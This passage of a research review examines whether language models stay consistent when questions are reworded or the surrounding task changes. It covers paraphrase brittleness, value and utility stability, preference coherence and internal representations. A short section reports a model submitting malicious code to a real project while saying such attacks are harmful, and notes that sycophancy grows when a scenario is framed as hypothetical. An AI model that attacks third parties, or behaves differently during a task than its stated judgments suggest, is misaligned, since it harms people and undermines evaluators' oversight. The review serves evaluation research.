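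So crude scoring has exaggerated models' sensitivity to rewording, especially in comparisons between models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues found large gaps between paraphrases when they used a model to grade the answers.

### Steady averages, changing answers

Average accuracy can also hide changes on individual questions. It stays the same if a new template makes a model fail ten questions it used to get right and pass ten it used to fail. For *Flaw or Artifact?*, people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved under the judge, yet the verdict on 14 per cent of the sampled questions depended on the template. The figure was 27 per cent across all six benchmarks and 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The paper presents these results as evidence that templates matter little,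 but they support that conclusion only weakly.

The most stable benchmark in that check was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where 88 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the model tested, GPT-4.1-mini, gets only about 16 per cent of SimpleQA questions right, so most of the unchanged verdicts were probably on questions it got wrong every time.

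Faghih and his co-authors at the University of Maryland reworded the questions, not just the template around them. Average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less, but for some models, the verdict on more than a fifth of questions differed between the original wording and the majority of wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all 13 models did worse on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3 to 6 points. One possible reason is that the models trained on GSM8K, which has been public since 2021. Some paraphrases may also have been slightly harder to follow.

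### Accessibility

In October 2026 the same group proposed a measure that keeps the information an average loses. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, define the accessibility of a question q as the probability that a model answers it correctly under a randomly chosen formulation f:

A_q = Pr_f [the answer to f is correct]

In practice, they estimate A_q as the share of tested formulations that the model gets right. A question is reliable for a model if that share is 1, absent if it is 0, and brittle if it is in between.

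A rewording that changes a question's meaning would make a consistent model look inconsistent, so the measure depends on the quality of the paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates, following cues such as "reorder the clauses" or "make it more casual". The researchers discarded any that shared more than 80 per cent of their words with the original. Two other OpenAI models then had to confirm that each candidate kept the original meaning, and a separate model had to judge that each sentence implied the other. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 97 to 98 per cent. Each remaining question had at least five formulations, and typically seven to ten.

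The study ran 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, always taking the most probable token so as to limit chance variation. Besides SimpleQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), it used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The table gives the median over models, in per cent:

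| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the typical model got about half the questions right as originally worded, but fewer than a fifth right in every wording tested. These labels are strict, because one failure in ten wordings makes a question brittle, and testing more wordings can only increase the brittle share. A more forgiving measure counts only the questions where the model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most of the others. These made up 15 per cent of TruthfulQA questions and 3 per cent of GSM8K questions.

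How much brittleness matters depends on what happens after a wrong answer. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can reject bad code and try again, so one success in several attempts is enough. An assistant that sends out letters nobody checks has to be right each time. For k independently chosen formulations, Faghih and colleagues define a score for each situation, averaging over questions:

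Access@k = E[1 − (1 − A_q)^k]

Reliable@k = E[A_q^k]

Access@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do.

Imagine an erratic model with A_q = 0.8 on every question, and an all-or-nothing model with A_q = 1 on 80 per cent of questions and 0 on the rest. On a single wording of each question, both would be expected to score 80 per cent. With five attempts, the erratic model fails them all with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.0003, and gets them all right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The all-or-nothing model gains nothing from another attempt and loses nothing by one:

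| Attempts | Erratic: Access@k | Erratic: Reliable@k | All-or-nothing: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.328 | 0.8 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.107 | 0.8 |

Real models fall between these extremes, but some pairs differ in the same way. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B are within 0.1 points of each other in average accessibility on MMLU, but Llama-3 is 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. On tool calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B have nearly equal averages, but GPT-5.4-Mini is more dependable, while Qwen eventually succeeds on more tasks.

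Faghih and colleagues report that among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Access@2 and Reliable@2 ranked the models in opposite orders 53 per cent of the time. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the two scores always add up to twice the average (1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A). If two models have exactly the same average, whichever scores higher on one measure must score lower on the other. Large reversals, like the one between the two Llama models, are uncommon. Both differences were larger than 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

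### Rewording compared with asking again

A question may be brittle only because the model is unsure of the answer, in which case repeating it in the same words would also produce different results. To test this, Faghih and colleagues asked four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, using seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7.

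In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6 per cent of pairs with the same wording and 17.2 per cent of pairs with different wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1 per cent of questions right, so few pairs could include a correct answer.

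The difference between those two rates has a simple meaning. Let p_f be the chance of a correct answer under formulation f. Two answers to the same formulation disagree with probability 2p_f(1 − p_f), and answers to formulations f and g disagree with probability p_f(1 − p_g) + p_g(1 − p_f). Averaging over formulations and subtracting leaves

disagreement across wordings − disagreement within a wording = 2 Var(p_f)

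For Qwen, the left-hand side is 0.106, so the variance is 0.053 and the standard deviation is 0.23. Across all the questions, including those where wording made no difference, changing the wording typically moved Qwen's chance of a correct answer by around 23 percentage points.

This is much clearer evidence than the small paraphrase test by Trhlik and colleagues, whose result was hard to tell from chance. It also matters for testing, because many developers estimate reliability by running one prompt several times. When Faghih and colleagues instead spread five attempts over five wordings, Access@5 rose by 1 to 10 points and Reliable@5 fell by up to 11 points. Repeating a single prompt therefore makes a model look less able and more dependable than it would be for people who each phrase the question their own way.

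Some noise remains even without sampling, for the reasons Thinking Machines identified. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with identical settings, between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of answers were graded differently. This changed the estimated accessibility of 5 to 12 per cent of questions, so small changes on individual questions mean little.

### Does capability bring consistency?

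Larger models are usually more accurate, but they could still be just as erratic on the questions they can answer. Faghih and colleagues compared models before and after 119 changes, such as moving to the next larger model in a family, switching on a model's built-in step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"), or using software that searches for a better instruction. Because the original wording is one of those tested, every question that a model gets right in all wordings is also right in the original. Dividing the two percentages therefore gives the share of a model's correct answers that survive every rewording. The last column does this with the study's averages:

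| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Right in every wording (%) | Correct answers that survive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | TruthfulQA | 41.7 → 50.9 | 15.5 → 22.5 | 37% → 44% |
| Larger model | GSM8K | 88.0 → 94.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 | 77% → 86% |
| Larger model | MMLU | 67.2 → 75.3 | 47.0 → 56.1 | 70% → 75% |
| Thinking | TruthfulQA | 39.5 → 54.0 | 13.7 → 23.9 | 35% → 44% |
| Thinking | GSM8K | 89.6 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 78.3 | 79% → 84% |
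| Thinking | MMLU | 70.1 → 67.1 | 51.6 → 40.6 | 74% → 61% |
| Optimised prompt | TruthfulQA | 49.0 → 56.7 | 19.2 → 28.3 | 39% → 50% |
| Optimised prompt | GSM8K | 92.2 → 89.6 | 60.0 → 57.0 | 65% → 64% |

Larger models do better on all three benchmarks in the table, and the same calculation gives gains on mathematics and tool calls. They get more questions right, and more of their right answers stay right when the question is reworded. Faghih and colleagues stress that changing the model also makes some questions less accessible, and report that a step up in size does this to 5 per cent of questions on GSM8K. But rerunning Qwen-3 8B unchanged made 5.3 per cent of questions less accessible, so the effect they report could be entirely noise.

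The results for thinking on MMLU are too large to dismiss as rerun noise, although the researchers measured that noise only on GSM8K. With thinking on, 25 per cent of questions became more accessible and 32 per cent became less accessible. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the original wording rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it got right in every wording fell by 4.4 points. The scoring may again be a cause, since MMLU is the only one of the six benchmarks on which a program has to extract the chosen option from the reply, and long reasoning can change how a reply ends. Another possible cause, which the data don't separate from the first, is that a chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

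Prompt optimisation made models considerably more accurate and dependable on TruthfulQA, but slightly less so on GSM8K, where they had little room to improve. Telling 21 models to reason step by step on TruthfulQA barely changed their average accuracy and dependability, but only because 21 per cent of questions became more accessible while 20 per cent became less accessible.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the sources of consistency in 50 open models. They measured not only whether the answer changed but which combinations of words in the question it depended on. To do this, they masked words and recorded v, the log-odds the model gave to the correct answer. For the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, the interaction between the two words is

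I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

If these four values are 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, then I is 2.3, the part of the output that neither word produces alone. The same formula extends to larger groups of words, and the interactions add up exactly to the model's output.

Qin and colleagues then made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how far the important interactions moved relative to their size. On their scale from 0 to 2, the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 and the least steady, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series, and nearly all instruction-tuned models were steadier than their base models. Adding worked examples to the prompt also made models steadier, and the first example usually gave most of the benefit.

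Mixture-of-experts models were also more sensitive than dense models, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a trivial change of template may send the same question to different sub-networks.

Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions reversed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. This is possible because the output is a sum of interactions, so opposite changes can cancel, and because one answer can lead by enough to stay ahead despite large changes. The models may therefore be less stable than their answers suggest. However, the method tends to magnify instability. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 separate outputs, most of them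 for garbled sentences, and small fluctuations in each can add up. This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and that the factors that stabilized simpler interactions had little effect on them.

Some studies have found the opposite. Cao and colleagues found that the spread in performance between paraphrases grew with size in Llama-2 chat models. *Promptception* (2025) tested ten models that handle images as well as text, using 61 types of prompt, and found the proprietary models more sensitive to phrasing than the open ones. It attributes this to the proprietary models following instructions more closely. If so, some of the extra sensitivity comes from being better at following instructions, since changing an instruction has no effect on a model that ignores it.

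For the newest models, the best evidence is Humanity's First Exam, although it tests more than paraphrase. Kelly and colleagues ran its 136 families of related questions on 18 models. Twelve of them, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each solved at least 98.5 per cent of the families when one success in several tries was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent when they had to be right consistently. These twelve models therefore differed much more in consistency than in whether they could solve the questions at all.

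Even the five best models dropped from about 97 per cent on a single try to about 86 per cent under the strict standard, but a fall of that size could occur even if the variants had no effect. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on every try would get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time, and eight in a row 78 per cent. The exam also overstates how often such models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues included a question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong in four attempts.

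Misreading images accounts for 73 per cent of the remaining errors. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the most common kinds are misjudged positions or paths (31 per cent) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text, which would make sense if the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason. Consistency on the exam is nevertheless improving quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on it within six months.

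### Ability, or the prompt?

On the competence view, most differences between wordings should disappear once a test makes fewer irrelevant demands. This has turned out largely true for average scores. When a judge accepts any reply with the right meaning, changing the template barely moves a model's average, and the large swings reported in earlier papers seem to be partly due to scoring that missed correct answers. The prediction fails for individual questions, where a substantial share of verdicts still change even with good scoring and carefully checked paraphrases.

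The competence view is better supported on what a single failure means. Of the GSM8K problems that the typical model failed in their original wording, it solved 64 per cent in at least one other wording and 28 per cent in most wordings. A model can't easily guess the numerical answer to a maths problem, so in many of these cases it had the ability but didn't show it when given the original wording.

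This argument doesn't apply to multiple choice. A model that guessed afresh among four options each time would get 1 − 0.75⁷ = 87 per cent of questions right at least once in seven wordings. The median on MMLU, where questions typically had seven wordings, was also 87 per cent. This figure alone therefore doesn't show that models do better than guessing, though on average they do much better.

The prompt view is right about the brittle questions, where whether a model can do the task depends on the wording. This fits Sadrieh's finding that the effect of a wording depends heavily on the question. But on GSM8K, the typical model gives the same verdict on about 80 per cent of questions whatever the wording, and most models become steadier as they grow. On TruthfulQA, the verdict depends on the wording for more than half the questions. The prompt view therefore describes some tasks reasonably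 well and others poorly, and an average score can't show which.

Measuring the effect of rewording need not take more model calls than an ordinary test. Faghih and colleagues simulated asking half of a benchmark's questions in two wordings each, which takes as many calls as asking every question once. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the resulting estimates were almost always within 5 points of the full result, both for the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings and for the share answered correctly in at least one.

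## Do a model's values and conduct hold when the task around them changes?

The choice between saving 100 elephants and receiving $10,000 has no right answer, unlike a maths problem. Researchers can still test whether a model's choices on such questions are consistent with each other, and whether they stay the same when the question comes up during another task.

### The case for stable values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of about 500 in 30 categories, including religion, sport and legal rights for AI systems. For each model, the researchers then looked for a single scale of value that could account for all its choices.

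They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a noise level σ, and assumes that the utility the chooser acts on varies around μ from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion, so

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 into 84 per cent and a difference of 2 into 98 per cent. A program searches for the values of μ and σ that make the recorded choices most probable.

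Suppose the noise levels make the denominator 1 for every pair. If a model picks $10,000 over $100 in 84 per cent of trials, their utilities differ by about 1.0. If it picks preventing one death over $10,000 in 93 per cent of trials, those utilities differ by about 1.5. The scale then predicts that it will pick preventing the death over $100 in 99.4 per cent of trials, because Φ(2.5) = 0.994. If the model does so in only 70 per cent, the three outcomes don't fit on this scale. With 500 outcomes there are nearly 125,000 pairs, so a good fit is hard to get by chance.

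Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the models' preferences well, that the fit improved with model size, and that models from different developers had similar utilities. The results held when the questions were translated into seven languages, when the phrasing, capitalisation or option labels changed, and when unrelated text was added before the question. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger, and that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

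In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. A model's answers varied from query to query but usually clustered tightly. In 11 of 21 representative models, the spread was smaller than in any national group.

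That comparison overstates how steady the models are, because it compares the spread between different people in a country with the spread between repeated answers from one model. One person who filled in the survey many times would also vary less than a whole country. The models differed in steadiness too, with a dispersion of 0.08 for GPT-4.1 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The same choice in a different job

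None of the changes Mazeika and colleagues tried gave the model another task. Trhlik and colleagues added a line above the question naming a task, such as writing a news article, and a line below it with an instruction to reason within that context before choosing. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

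In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, have standard indicators. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found a difference in 111 of 300 tests (37 per cent). The share was the same for Llama-3.3-70B alone, although changing the wording or temperature rarely made a difference for that model. Llama-3.1-8B was the least affected by context (15 of 60 tests) and Claude the most (33 of 60).

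Changing the writing task, for example from a school essay to a Reddit post, made a difference in 31 per cent of the tests on the two factual traits, even though facts such as a country's life expectancy don't depend on the task. It made a difference in 40 per cent of the tests on matters of taste. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most for the least objective questions. Claude was an exception, showing a difference more often on the factual traits (14 of 20 tests) than on the others (19 of 40).

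Part of the explanation may be statistical. If a model gives the same answer on every repeat, the test can detect a very small change. By the test's formula, completely reversing the model's choice on one of the 105 pairs of countries would produce a significant result if all the other choices stayed the same. The test therefore shows that context has an effect but gives little information about its size, and a more decisive model can look more sensitive to context than a hesitant one.

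The researchers also measured the gap between the average rank of richer Global North countries and that of Global South countries. Across contexts, the gap moved by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on matters of taste and 0.4 places on factual traits. All five models shifted toward the South when writing a video script and toward the North when asked the bare question. Kerche and colleagues had earlier audited GPT-4o-mini using bare questions and reported a built-in preference for the North. On matters of taste, three of the five newer models leaned toward the South overall.

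### One scale of value in five contexts

The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' test with 50 outcomes. In each context, the models chose between every pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The overall order hardly changed. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Even so, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. These results are compatible, as the formula for the correlation shows:

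ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an outcome's two ranks and n is 50. A correlation of 0.96 implies an average d² of about 17, so outcomes can move by around four places while the overall order stays much the same. On average, they moved 2.5 places. The 60.8 per cent also counts any outcome that moved in at least one of ten pairs of contexts, so adding contexts would tend to raise it. Of the individual tests, 21.9 per cent were significant.

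| Kind of outcome | Example | Average movement (places out of 50) | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100 elephants saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | One death prevented in a given region | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own fate | Its shutdown stopped | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI agency | An AI gains 100,000 graphics chips | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | Receiving $1 million | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | Nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

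Trhlik and colleagues again attribute the differences between rows to how subjective each subject is. How far apart the outcomes are in value could be just as important. Nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease are so far apart that a moderate shift can't reverse their order. The outcomes about human life differ mostly in the region where someone is saved, so they probably lie close together, and a small shift is enough to reorder them.

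Some of the reorderings would still worry a safety tester. For six of the seven world regions, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death there when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. One of those three was the bare question, so a tester who used only the bare question would have missed the problem.

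### How far do exchange rates move?

Mazeika and colleagues also derived exchange rates from their scale, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. Trhlik and colleagues tested a simpler quantity, the ratio of two utilities, |μ_A / μ_B|, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

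This figure overstates how much a typical change of context matters, because it grows with the number of contexts compared. The gap between the best and worst wordings in Cao and colleagues' study grows with the number of wordings in the same way. Between two contexts, the ratios typically differed by a factor of 1.55. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 between the highest and lowest ratios across five contexts, and about 3.3 across ten. A study with ten contexts could produce a much larger figure for models that were no less stable.

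Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If outcome A has a utility of 2.0 and B has 0.1, the ratio is 20, but raising B by only 0.1 halves it to 10. This probably explains much of the most extreme variation, in the top 5 per cent of pairs, whose ratios differed across contexts by a factor of 38 or more, averaged over the five models.

The problem is smaller when the denominator is fixed and clearly valued. The value of saving a life relative to receiving $1 million differed by a factor of 1.84 between the extreme contexts and 1.36 between two typical ones. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of this difference, because each utility is estimated from 980 choices (20 against each of 49 alternatives). One could measure how much it does explain by splitting the choices from a single context in half, fitting utilities to each half, and comparing the ratios in the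 same way.

Even a perfectly measured ratio of utilities is an exchange rate for lives only if the model values two lives exactly twice as much as one.

### Changed values, or a different genre?

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A ghostwriter might call one country cool in a Reddit post and another in a school essay without changing her mind about either. The researchers instructed the models to reason within the context, which encourages such adaptation.

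The results fit the selection view better than the prompt view in one respect. With the video script and the bare question, five models from different developers shifted in the same direction. We would expect this if each context calls up a kind of writing that all the models have learned, but not if every new prompt simply produced new behaviour. Models writing news also settled on a winner about halfway through their reasoning, while those writing a video script or answering the bare question did so only in the last third. But Trhlik and colleagues found similar patterns of choice when they allowed only a one-token answer, so the shifts don't depend on the written reasoning.

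The cause of the shift matters to Mazeika and colleagues' argument, though not to a company that sells a news-writing tool, since its readers get the biased article either way. A model could have one set of values and also know what suits Reddit. The five sets of utilities would then mostly measure its knowledge of genres. Asking the model afterwards for its own opinion wouldn't settle this, because that question is just another context. The bare question is also a context, and it produced the second most unusual set of utilities of the five, after Reddit. So there is little reason to treat its answers as the model's real opinion and the other four sets as departures from it.

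### Choices outside the original list

A model's scale of value should also predict its choices about outcomes that weren't on the list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote better and worse versions of each. An invented example would be a vaccine that slightly eases the symptoms of a disease, one that prevents severe illness, and one that prevents infection altogether. If a model prefers the middle vaccine to some other outcome B, it should also prefer the best vaccine to B. Otherwise its preferences are circular, with the best vaccine above the middle one, the middle one above B, and B above the best.

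The researchers built 100 such ladders of seven steps each, after discarding those on which a judge model couldn't reliably recover the intended order. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. With p₁ to p₇ as the shares of trials in which the model chose each step over a given outcome, a ladder passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of these comparisons passed. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 per cent of the time, so they could generally tell which version was better.

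The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, dips in only about 8 per cent of steps would produce a pass rate of 59.5 per cent. A rising curve also accounted for most of the variation in the models' choices. These results are consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences have a general direction, but they contradict the idea that a model applies one exact scale to every new case.

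The measure can also be too lenient. A model passes if it gives the same answer at all seven steps, since equal shares don't count as a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had the lowest score of any chat model, 25.3 per cent, but showed such a trend in 86 per cent of cases. So the models' scores may differ partly because some models react less to the steps of the ladder.

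Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size, and they argue that reasoning matters more. Their figures for models tested both ways are less uniform than that:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
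| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The large gains were all in one model family, and GLM-4.5 got worse. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of comparisons about life and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which contains more disagreement about freedom than about whether a species should survive.

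### Asking for a price in two ways

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay, in dollars, for specific flights, apartments and hotel rooms. This tests a model's judgment of somebody else's preferences, so it bears on the model's own values only indirectly, but the answers can be checked against each other with simple arithmetic.

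Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for room X and $380 for room Y. X costs $200 and Y costs $250, so the traveller gains $100 by booking X and $130 by booking Y. The traveller would therefore be indifferent between the rooms if the price of Y rose by $30. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked for the size of that increase directly. A self-consistent model should answer $30, at least on average over the 15 times they asked each question.

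Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different answers in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, they clearly favoured different offers, so a travel assistant's recommendation could depend on how its programmer phrased the request. Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of item values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The best fit still left an error of 2 to 6 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

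Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest statistically significant inconsistencies but the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes an inconsistency harder to establish. Each type of question had only one wording, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording rather than the type. People's stated prices also depend on how someone asks, and without a human comparison it isn't clear whether the models are less consistent than people.

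### Keeping a policy or adopting it

A small change in how a question describes the world can have a large effect on a model's advice. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (2026) asked six chatbots about policies that traded lower emissions against another good. In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

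The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1 to 100 per cent, in steps of one percentage point. They presented every version once as a new policy and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 responses in total. The chatbots favoured going ahead with a policy about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

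Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes the difference as "7.5 times more likely", but 7.5 is an odds ratio. The overall rate only about doubles, from 34% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, from (70/30) ÷ (34/66). The 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario and chatbot.

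Not all of this is inconsistency, because repealing a policy and declining to adopt it are different acts, and someone might reasonably keep a rule that people have already adapted to. A tendency to answer no could also contribute, since it would produce the cautious reply to both "Should we introduce the pause?" and "Should we repeal it?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study of moral dilemmas in which models had a systematic yes–no bias that people didn't share, and a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. An experimenter could separate a tendency to say no from a preference for caution by asking "Should we keep the pause?", to which the cautious answer is yes.

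### From stated choices to conduct

All these experiments record what a model chooses or recommends when asked. There is less evidence on how context changes a model's conduct. In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training course took seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reworded them in 26 ways and gave them to 14 models. The results varied so much between tests and models that the participants found no general pattern by type of rewording or model capability.

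The design was unlikely to reveal a subtle effect, because each rewording ran only four times per model. A model that is dishonest half the time would look completely honest or completely dishonest in one in eight sets of four runs. On the sycophancy test, the models did vary more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. The only consistent effect came from presenting a situation as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic. This effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that link with capability.

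In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful, so its answers were a poor guide to its behavior during the task.

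## Do relations among internal representations survive a change of prompt?

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that almost any change of prompt changes a model's final hidden state. But the relational structure of a set of hidden states, meaning the pattern of similarities and differences among them, can stay the same even when every state moves to a new position. Turning a map of Europe upside down moves every city, but Paris is still closer to Brussels than to Rome. A new prompt might likewise move the whole set of hidden states without changing the pattern, or it might change the pattern too.

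### Comparing patterns instead of positions

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two sets of representations using the distances between items within each set. A researcher runs a set of items, such as 100 short stories, through a model under prompt A, records one hidden state per story, and puts the distance between every pair of hidden states in a matrix. The same stories under prompt B give a second matrix. The correlation between the two matrices shows whether stories far apart under one prompt are also far apart under the other. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

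Real hidden states consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the method works. Suppose three items lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Change | New positions | Distances | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1 |
| Shift | (5, 2), (6, 2), (5, 3) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1 |
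| Doubling in size | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2, 2, 2.83 | 1 |
| Threefold stretch of one axis | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3, 1, 3.16 | 0.87 |

Only the stretch changes the pattern. The first two distances were equal, and now one is three times the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares patterns with a single formula. Put the hidden states under prompt A in a matrix X and those under prompt B in a matrix Y, with one row per item, and subtract its average from each column. Then

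CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0, for patterns with nothing in common, to 1. Subtracting the averages removes any shift, and changes of overall size and rotations cancel out, so CKA is exactly 1 for the first four rows of the table. For the threefold stretch it is 5.56 / (1.05 × 6.20), or 0.85. Stretching the axis by only half gives 0.96.

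CKA can come out too high when there are few items. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so any two sets of them have nearly the same pattern of distances. Two unrelated sets of n random points, spread evenly in d dimensions, score about d / (d + n), which is about 0.995 for 20 points in 4,096 dimensions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses a corrected version that avoids this by leaving out each item's similarity to itself.

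### A new question stretches the pattern

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same items with different questions and looked for a rule that turns the hidden states under one question into those under another. They used six datasets and six models, three that take only text and three that also take images, none much larger than 8 billion parameters. One dataset had 1,920 short stories that combined eight emotions with eight topics, and the question changed from the story's topic to its emotion. For photographs, the question could change from whether there were people to how many there were. Each hidden state came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

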